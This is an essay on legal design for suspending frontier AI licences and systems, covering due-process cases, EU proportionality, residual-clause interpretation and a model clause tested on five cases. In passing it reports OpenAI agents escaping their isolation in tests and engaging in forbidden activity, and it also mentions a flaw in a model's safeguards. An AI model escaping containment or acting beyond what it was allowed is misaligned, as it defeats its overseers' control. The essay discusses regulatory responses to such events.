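Section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal agencies, normally requires an agency to give a company two things before suspending its licence: written notice of the facts, and a chance to show that it complies with the law or to start complying. The exceptions are wilful violations and cases where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise".

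A regulator using Clause A could often rely on the first exception, because serious abuses of trust are usually deliberate. Some courts have also treated careless disregard of a legal duty as wilful. The section covers only licences, which it defines broadly enough to include approvals and registrations. If the law let companies release AI systems without permission, an order suspending a system would not suspend a licence, and the company would have to rely on the Constitution.

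The constitutional test weighs the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards against the government's interest. Mark and Scher treat *Bell v. Burson* (1971) as the main warning for AI licensing. Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they put up money to cover possible claims. One driver was a clergyman whose car had been hit by a five-year-old on a bicycle, and the state refused to consider whether he was at fault. The Supreme Court held that Georgia had to consider fault before suspending his licence, because its scheme was based on liability. Clause A also depends on fault, so a hearing limited to whether the system was dangerous would be inadequate.

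In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Court has allowed officials to seize diseased food without a prior hearing, and Mark and Scher think it would probably also allow them to suspend a model that posed an imminent danger without one. The Court's decisions on later hearings show how quickly they must follow.

In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York racing officials suspended a trainer for 15 days after a laboratory found a stimulant in his horse. The Court accepted that they could act on the test result before a hearing. But the law set no deadline for the hearing and gave officials 30 days after it to decide. The Court found this unconstitutional because the trainer could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on his case.

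In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), by contrast, the Court upheld a suspension. A grand jury had charged a bank president with making false statements to a federal regulator, which then suspended him. He might have had to wait up to 90 days for a decision. The Court unanimously allowed the suspension despite the possible wait, largely because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause.

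| Power | Basis for acting before a hearing | Time allowed for a decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York trainers' licences | laboratory test | no deadline for the hearing, then 30 days | unconstitutional |
| Federal suspension of bank officers | grand jury charges | 30 days to the hearing, then 60 days | upheld |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Secretary's preliminary determination | 30 days from the company's request | untested |
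| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary's determination | five days without an answer count as a refusal | untested |

The FRONTIER Act's timetable is shorter than the one in *Mallen*, but nobody independent would have checked the accusation first. A court might therefore want a faster decision, particularly if a competitor could replace the model within weeks. The Kill Switch Act is quick but allows the Secretary to refuse by not replying, which hardly gives the company a hearing. The Act also gives access to an appeals court, which might make up for this if the judges could pause the order.

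A prompt hearing has to give the company at least an account of the evidence and a chance to answer it, which the Supreme Court required for Lisa Cook. Someone with the power to lift the suspension then has to decide before it has done most of its damage. That person can usually come from the agency that ordered the suspension. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a Wisconsin medical board to investigate a doctor and then hold the hearing on suspending his licence.

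These duties apply even when some of the evidence is secret. In 2012 the president ordered a Chinese-owned company, Ralls, to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled two years later that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. An AI company suspended on national security grounds could ask for the same.

### What European courts would ask

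European courts accept broad wording at least as readily. The principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear enough for people to foresee their consequences. The European Court of Human Rights held in 1979 that people need only be able to foresee these to a reasonable degree, with legal advice if necessary, and accepted that many laws are unavoidably vague. A large AI developer would struggle to show that "serious abuse of trust" is too vague to meet that standard.

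A developer could do better by arguing that the suspension was disproportionate. A measure must be suitable for its purpose, go no further than necessary and not impose an excessive burden. If the developer could make a chatbot safe by switching off one feature, the regulator would have to explain why it suspended the whole system. American courts can consider proportionality when they ask whether a decision was arbitrary, but European courts treat it as a separate requirement.

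When national authorities restrict an AI system under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, EU market surveillance rules also require them to state the exact grounds. They must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act. In urgent cases they can act at once, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

In 1983, Swedish officials withdrew a restaurant's alcohol licence over irregularities in its accounts. The European Court of Human Rights found the withdrawal severe but proportionate in *Tre Traktörer v. Sweden* (1989). Sweden still lost part of the case, because the restaurant could not challenge the decision in court.

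Judges can also be fairly generous to regulators when the danger is uncertain. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not proved that it made human infections harder to treat. The court held that EU institutions did not have to wait for proof but could not act on a purely hypothetical risk. This reasoning would help a regulator facing a possibly dangerous model, if the law allowed suspension because of a hazard.

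### Making the ground more definite

A regulator can clarify a vague ground without going back to the legislature. In the Flipside case, the U.S. Supreme Court thought the village might narrow its ordinance through regulations, and said that regulations are often enough to clarify economic rules. The village also let businesses petition for an official interpretation, though Flipside never asked for one. An AI regulator could offer such interpretations to developers unsure about a planned release.

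The quickest method is for the regulator to publish guidance. It could announce that it considers withholding a required test result a serious abuse of trust, but does not consider a clerical error one if the company corrects it within a week. American agencies can publish such interpretations without public consultation. Courts need not accept them, but give them more weight if they are thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. Guidance also restricts the regulator, which would find it hard to suspend a developer for doing something it had described as acceptable.

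Formal regulations have more legal force but take longer. According to Mark and Scher, White House review can last 90 days before public consultation and another 90 afterwards, with 30 to 60 days for comments in between. Together, these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting drafting and answering the comments, and a complex rule could take a year. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process. That would save time, but companies would lose a chance to point out unclear wording before it applied to them.

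Published decisions show how the regulator applies the words to companies. In the Wyndham case, the court pointed to the Federal Trade Commission's complaints against other businesses and a 2007 security guide. The commission could build this record because companies often lose customers' data.

Suspensions of frontier models are likely to be much rarer. At one contested case every two years, a regulator would need 20 years to produce ten precedents, and the early ones would concern models that nobody still used. Many disputes would also end in voluntary withdrawal, with no published decision. The regulator could learn faster by publishing its warnings and its reasons for not suspending systems, with sensitive details removed. It could also work through hypothetical cases in its guidance. This would take much of the same work as writing a list, though the regulator could revise the guidance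 without waiting for Congress. A new agency head could also withdraw it.

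## Can one clause combine a list with a general ground?

One clause can combine a list with a general ground. The US impeachment clause, for example, names treason and bribery and then adds "other high Crimes and Misdemeanors". But courts often interpret general words in light of the list beside them, so wording meant to cover unforeseen cases may not cover them. Drafters can reduce this problem by stating the general ground separately and breaking it into parts that a regulator can prove.

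Drafters can choose from at least four designs: a list with a residual clause, a general ground with examples, a general ground for short suspensions and a list for long ones, and a list that the regulator can amend.

### A list with a residual clause

Parchomovsky and Stein (2015), in *Catalogs*, argue that legal theorists have overlooked this design by treating rules and standards as the only options. One example is a law against leaving a dog, a cat "or another pet" unattended in a parked car. Naming the animals creates a rule, so a judge can't excuse someone who left a dog in the car for a good reason. The phrase "or another pet" can also cover a hamster, if people ordinarily keep hamsters as pets. It doesn't cover an alligator, because the judge has to ask whether the animal is like a cat or a dog, not whether protecting it would reduce cruelty. The list grows as courts decide cases,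 and each decision makes the next one easier.

Under the legal principle of *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind", general words that follow a list cover only things similar to the listed ones. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fischer v. United States* (2024) illustrates this with a zoo sign that tells visitors not to pet, feed or yell at the animals, throw things at them "or otherwise disturb them". Someone who eats lunch in front of a hungry gorilla may well disturb it but has not broken the rule, because the listed examples all involve harassing the animals directly.

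The case shows how a list can narrow a general ground so that it may not cover an unforeseen event. Joseph Fischer allegedly joined the crowd that broke into the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and delayed Congress's count of the electoral votes. Prosecutors charged him under a law that Congress had passed after the energy company Enron's auditor shredded documents. Its first part punishes anyone who corruptly destroys or alters records to keep them out of an official proceeding. Its second part punishes anyone who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" such a proceeding. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the second part covers only interference with records, testimony and other things used in the proceeding, although stopping the count seems to fit its words easily.

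Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, accepted that Congress had not had a riot in mind and asked who could blame it for "that failure of imagination", but she thought the words covered the riot anyway. A drafter who adds a residual clause to an AI law is also trying to cover cases no one foresaw, and *Fischer* shows that a court may not read the clause that broadly.

Adding a general ground to Clause B, the specimen list, would be especially hard. Suppose the clause ended with "or the developer otherwise endangered the public". Its first four items are failures to deal properly with the regulator, and the fifth is harm above a stated amount. A court looking for what they have in common could conclude that the clause covers only disobedience, or only things that have already gone wrong. Either reading could exclude an honest developer whose model can teach an amateur to make a pathogen but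 has not yet hurt anyone.

Courts can also read a residual clause as requiring the same state of mind as the listed items. American bankruptcy law does not let people escape debts that arise from fraud, embezzlement, larceny or "defalcation" by someone managing another person's property. The dictionary definition of defalcation includes an innocent failure to meet an obligation, but Parchomovsky and Stein explain that the Supreme Court limited the term in 2013 to conduct as blameworthy as the other items on the list. If an AI law lists several kinds of deception and then adds general words, a court may similarly conclude that the general words require bad faith.

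Judges can disagree about what listed items have in common. In *The Association Game*, Ziemnick (2025) discusses a closely related principle, that a word takes its meaning from the words around it. He notes that interpreters struggle to find a common theme and that some scholars think judges can use the search to bring in their own policy views. He wants judges to identify the theme clearly. Drafters could state the theme themselves by ending the list with "or any other act that deprives the regulator of information it needs to judge a serious danger".

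### When a residual clause is too vague

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a residual clause. A federal law set a minimum sentence of 15 years for possessing a gun illegally after three convictions for a "violent felony". The law's definition of that term listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes using explosives, and the residual clause added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk" of injury. The government argued that Samuel Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun fell under this clause.

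The Court found two faults that together made the clause unconstitutional. First, judges had to assess the risk of an imagined "ordinary case" of the crime, ignoring what the defendant had done. They had no reliable way to decide what an ordinary attempted burglary involved. The homeowner might give chase and end up in a fight with the burglar, or might shout from a window and scare him off. Second, the clause did not make clear how much risk was enough, and the listed crimes gave little help because their own risks varied widely.

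Justice Antonin Scalia compared the clause to a list of fire-engine red, light pink, maroon, navy blue and other "shades of red". The phrase "shades of red" would have been clearer by itself.

The U.S. Supreme Court had tried to interpret the clause four times since 2007, using a different test almost every time. It had decided that attempted burglary and fleeing from the police in a car counted, but that drunk driving and failing to report to prison did not. In 2018 it struck down a second clause with the same two faults, even though the government was using it to deport someone, which is a civil measure.

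*Johnson* does not make every residual clause unsafe, because the Court did not doubt the validity of laws that apply words such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. An AI law should therefore apply its general ground to the particular system, including its safeguards, and not to a type of system. If the regulator could suspend any model "of a type that presents a serious risk", officials would have to imagine a typical model of that type, much as judges had to imagine a typical burglary.

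### A general ground with examples

Drafters can instead put the general ground first, as in "a serious abuse of trust, including forging a safety test or concealing an incident". Developers then know that forgery counts. The regulator should only have to show that a new kind of misconduct is a serious abuse of trust, not that it resembles forgery.

The examples may still narrow the ground. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreeing with the majority in *Fischer*, discussed an invented football rule against pulling an opponent's facemask or otherwise harming a player. The rule plainly doesn't cover insults, and Jackson added that it doesn't cover shooting or poisoning a player either, because its drafters would expect the police to handle those acts rather than the referee. So a list of examples can exclude conduct that is much worse than anything on it. If an AI law's examples were all about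 paperwork, a developer that deliberately released a dangerous model could argue that the legislature meant the ground to cover only milder offences. It would help to include at least one very serious example and to state that the examples do not limit the general words.

Examples can also make the ground too wide. If the clause lists "false statements to the regulator" as an example of a serious abuse of trust, an official could argue that a wrong office address is serious by definition. The clause should therefore make clear that a listed violation counts only when it is serious enough.

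### A general ground for short suspensions, a list for long ones

American drug law works roughly like this, with a general ground for suspending an approval and a list of grounds for withdrawing it. The reasoning is that a loosely worded power does less damage if its effects are brief. Jackson described a similar compromise in his discussion of the Model Penal Code, a template for American states' criminal laws. The Code includes a broad offence of obstructing the government, but only as a misdemeanour. Its drafters thought this offence offered "a hedge against the ingenuity of offenders" and let them define the serious crimes narrowly.

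The regulator could suspend an AI system for 14 days on a general ground, but would need a listed violation to extend the suspension. This would give officials time to investigate a new danger without letting them close a business on a vague accusation.

The design fails on the fifteenth day if the danger is real but not on the list. If Clause B were the list, the model that can help make a pathogen would return to the market, because its developer has broken no rule and nobody has been hurt. Officials would be tempted to issue one emergency order after another, which would turn the short suspension into a long one on the general ground. Adding a hazard ground to the list would solve this, but it would have to be fairly general too. It may be better to keep the same grounds throughout and require stronger evidence as the suspension gets longer.

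Two weeks can also be a long time for a company, because customers who depend on a model may switch to a competitor's within days and not come back.

### A list that the regulator can amend

Drug laws face a similar problem to AI laws, because chemists can modify an illegal drug into one that is not on the list. Congress therefore let the Attorney General add substances temporarily to Schedule I, the most restricted category, to avoid an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Drug Policy Facts' *Temporary Scheduling Authority of the US Attorney General and the DEA* explains that officials must consider a drug's history and current pattern of abuse, how widespread and lasting the abuse is, and the risk to public health. A temporary order needs 30 days' notice and ends after two years, according to the text on FindLaw. The Attorney General can extend it by a year while deciding whether to make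 the listing permanent.

An AI regulator with this power could add "giving substantial help to an attack on a power grid" to the list without waiting for the legislature. The new trigger would apply to every developer, and each could read it in advance. Because additions expire, someone would have to check whether they were still needed.

But this clause still relies on a general ground, because officials decide what counts as an imminent hazard when they add an item to the list rather than when they suspend a company. Thirty days' notice would also be far too slow for a dangerous model already in public use. If the regulator could skip the notice, it could write an item to fit one company's conduct and suspend that company the same day. Congress did something similar to Andrew Johnson when it passed the Tenure of Office Act and later impeached him for violating it.

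Legislatures can also lengthen expiry dates later. In 2012 Congress extended the length of temporary drug listings from one year to two, and of their renewals from six months to a year, according to the notes on govinfo. Officials may have needed the time to finish their studies, but each change also let them restrict a substance for longer without completing the ordinary procedure. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises statutes, courts cannot review these temporary orders.

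A British bill on the conduct of public officials is stricter. Ministers could urgently extend its duty of candour to new kinds of investigation, but the extension would lapse after 40 days unless both Houses approved it, according to the UK Parliament's explanatory notes. The same rule would work for a list of AI violations if the legislature could reliably find time to vote, but otherwise a useful addition might lapse because nobody had scheduled a debate.

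### What "serious abuse of trust" would have to mean

Whichever design they choose, drafters need a general ground that someone can prove. English law offers a model in misconduct in public office, an offence that judges developed without a statute. Some police officers stood by while a prisoner lay dying on the floor of a police station, and a jury acquitted them. The Attorney General then asked the Court of Appeal what the offence required. The judges named four elements, which the Court of Appeal's *Chapman & Ors, R. v* (2015) repeated:

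1. a public officer, acting as such,
2. wilfully neglects a duty or wilfully misconducts himself,
3. to such a degree that it amounts to an abuse of the public's trust,
4. without reasonable excuse.

Wilfulness requires the officer to know of the duty or to be reckless about whether it exists, according to a summary of *Attorney General’s Reference (No 3 of 2003)*. On how serious the misconduct must be, courts have drawn on *Shum Kwok Sher* (2002), a Hong Kong case about a senior official who favoured a company run by his relatives. Sir Anthony Mason wrote in that case that the departure from proper standards had to be serious and "not merely negligent".

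The third element is still evaluative. It is also circular, because it explains an abuse of trust as conduct bad enough to be one. The offence has been controversial for years. *Misconduct in public office*, a report by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, quotes a parliamentary committee that in 2010 called the law "unsatisfactory", partly because the maximum sentence was life imprisonment.

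The UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, which reached the House of Lords in July 2026, would abolish the offence and create more definite ones. One of them covers officials who mislead the public by a "seriously improper" act. The act must involve significant or repeated dishonesty about a matter of significant public concern, must have caused harm or been capable of causing it, and must depart significantly from how an official should behave. A court must also decide whether a reasonable person would consider the act seriously improper in all the circumstances. According to the explanatory notes, for example, an act is less likely to meet this test if a junior employee was following a manager's instructions.

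The bill cleverly combines a list with a general ground by using a list of minimum conditions to narrow the general words. A residual clause does the opposite, using general words to widen a list. Under the bill, an official is guilty only if the conduct meets the minimum conditions and a jury also finds it outrageous.

For AI developers, the abuse of trust can have three elements:

- **A duty to the regulator or the public.** The regulator has to identify a duty in the law or the licence. Without this, "trust" could include expectations that nobody told the developer about. The duties should include giving a full and accurate account of safety matters, because a developer can mislead officials without making a false statement.
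- **A knowing or reckless breach.** The developer knew that it was breaching the duty, or saw a real risk that it was and carried on anyway. Internal messages and test records can prove this. An honest mistake does not qualify.
- **Gravity.** The breach hid a serious danger or created a significant risk of serious harm. The regulator can prove this by showing what it would have done if it had known the truth.

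The British bill often uses the test of whether an official "ought to know" that an act is improper, which is easier to prove than recklessness. That standard would let an AI regulator suspend a careless developer. But many ordinary mistakes would also count as abuses of trust, and a separate hazard ground can cover carelessness that makes a system dangerous.

### An illustrative clause

The illustrative clause below combines these lessons. The numbers of days in it are rough guesses, and a real law would need definitions and rules about evidence.

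**Clause C (illustration)**

1. The regulator may suspend a developer's licence, and any system concerned, if the developer knowingly or recklessly breached a duty to the regulator or the public, and the breach hid a serious danger or created a significant risk of serious harm. These duties include giving the regulator a full and accurate account of safety matters.
2. The regulator may suspend a system if the risk of serious harm from it, with its present safeguards, is too great to accept while the regulator completes its ordinary procedure. This applies whether or not the developer is at fault, and whether the system is on the market, in internal use or under test.
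3. Forging a safety test and concealing an incident are examples of breaches under paragraph 1, if they meet its conditions. They do not limit that paragraph, and paragraph 1 does not limit paragraph 2.
4. The regulator needs reasonable grounds for an order, which lapses after 14 days. An independent tribunal may extend it by up to 60 days at a time if the regulator proves that the ground probably applies. The regulator may not issue a second order on the same facts.
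5. The order must state the ground, the evidence, why a narrower measure is not enough, why the regulator has not suspended comparable systems, and what the developer must do to have the order lifted. The regulator must publish it within three days, without details that would help an attacker.
6. If the developer asks for a review, the tribunal must hear both sides and decide within five days whether the regulator has reasonable grounds. The order stays in force until then.

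Paragraph 2 is separate because, under *Fischer* and the bankruptcy cases, a court might require bad faith if the paragraph followed a list of deceptions and began with "otherwise". Barrett illustrated two independent grounds with a rule suspending any player who punches an opponent to remove him from the game "or otherwise interrupts, hinders, or interferes with the game". She thought the rule would plainly cover players who ran onto the field to stop a kick, but the majority's approach makes this uncertain. Clause C therefore omits "otherwise" and states that neither ground depends on the other.

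The risk in paragraph 2 depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A small chance of a pandemic could be too great to accept for two months, while a high chance of some embarrassing answers would be acceptable. Weighing the two makes the paragraph less precise than a threshold, but a requirement that harm be "likely" would exclude some of the worst dangers.

### Five cases

The table applies the three clauses to five cases. The first and last are hypothetical, and the other three are real. In the first, a developer reports a serious incident two days late because an employee sent the form to the wrong office. In the last, a developer's chief executive criticises the government, and an official who wants to punish the company finds a wrong address in one of its filings.

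| Case | Should the regulator suspend? | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late filing | no | no | perhaps, until the report arrives | no |
| Cruise's withheld information | yes | probably, but open to dispute | probably not | yes, as a hazard |
| Hugging Face incident | yes, until the system is contained | probably not | probably not | yes, as a hazard |
| Fable 5 flaw | disputed | probably not | only if Anthropic refused an ordered fix | only with evidence of serious danger |
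| Order to punish a critic | no | possible | yes, for a false statement | harder, but still possible |

Clause B lets the regulator suspend a developer that "did not report a serious incident". A developer that reports late literally fits this description until it files the report. Once it has filed, lawyers could argue about whether a late report is a failure to report. Under Clause C, the relevant facts are that the developer was careless but not reckless, and that the delay hid nothing important for long.

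According to the officials, Cruise did not mention that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian but told them nothing false, so the first item in Clause B would probably not apply. The harm item might apply, but only if the legislature had set the threshold low enough to include one serious injury. Under Clause C, the taxi's behaviour would have justified an immediate order against the fleet, which ran the same software. The regulator could have added the fault ground later, when it had evidence of what Cruise's managers knew.

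In the Hugging Face case, Clause C covers the main model behind OpenAI's escaped agents even though the company used it only internally, and the clause has no exclusion for tests. But the danger came largely from how OpenAI had isolated the agents, so an order should have stopped only those tests, not the company's public products. It should also have ended once OpenAI fixed the problem.

**Fable 5.** Under Clause B, the government could have formally ordered Anthropic to fix the flaw in the model's safeguards, then suspended the model if the company refused. But the order would have needed its own legal basis, so the two sides would have argued about how serious the flaw was at that earlier stage instead. Clause C wouldn't have settled that argument either, but it would have required the government to explain why the flaw was dangerous when weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.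 If the government had no better evidence than it published, a tribunal would probably have lifted the suspension within five days of Anthropic's request, whereas customers waited 19 days.

Clause B is the worst of the three in the critic's case because a wrong address is a false statement. Under Clause A, the official would at least have to call the error a serious abuse of trust, which few judges would accept. Clause C requires a knowing or reckless breach with grave consequences, so a wrong address would not be enough.

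The comparison favors Clause C because its wording already takes account of these cases. A fairer test would use incidents that happen after the clause is written.

### Where Clause C still errs

An official determined to punish a critic could use the hazard ground instead. Most frontier models have some flaw in their safeguards, and the official could describe an ordinary one as too great a risk. The duty to explain why comparable systems remain available would make this harder to defend. But a tribunal might defer to the government on secret evidence, and even five days offline could ruin a product launch. The official could also get around the ban on a second order by finding another flaw.

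Paragraph 1 also doesn't settle whose knowledge counts as the developer's. An OpenAI team, for instance, noticed some of the agents' forbidden activity well before managers understood its significance. If any employee's knowledge counts, a large company could be "knowingly" in breach because of a message that nobody senior read. If only senior managers' knowledge counts, they have a reason not to ask what their staff have seen. The law could count the knowledge of staff responsible for safety and reporting, though a company could then make that group very small.

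The three elements also move some of the drafting problem to the duties. The regulator can use the fault ground only if the developer had a duty, so the ground doesn't cover conduct that the duties leave out. The general duty to give a full account of safety matters fills many of these gaps, but "full" and "safety matters" are themselves open to interpretation. A developer might honestly think that a strange result from an early experiment was not yet a safety matter.

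Some harm builds up too slowly for the hazard ground. Suppose a chatbot gradually makes a small share of its users more isolated and depressed. The total harm could be large, but the risk in any one month might be low enough to accept while the regulator held an ordinary hearing. Leaving the chatbot running until then may be right if the ordinary procedure takes weeks. But if it takes 18 months, as the Environmental Protection Agency expected for the weedkiller DCPA, the regulator will have to stretch the emergency power or leave the chatbot running all that time.

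Finally, Clause C does not let the regulator suspend the licence of a developer that is honest but incompetent. Such a company might lose test records, misunderstand its own results and miss warnings without being reckless. The regulator could suspend each dangerous system as it appeared, but the developer would keep its licence to build the next one. A third ground, that the developer is no longer capable of managing serious risks, would fill this gap. It would resemble the British requirement that financial firms be fit and proper, and it would bring back much of the discretion that the three elements were meant to limit.
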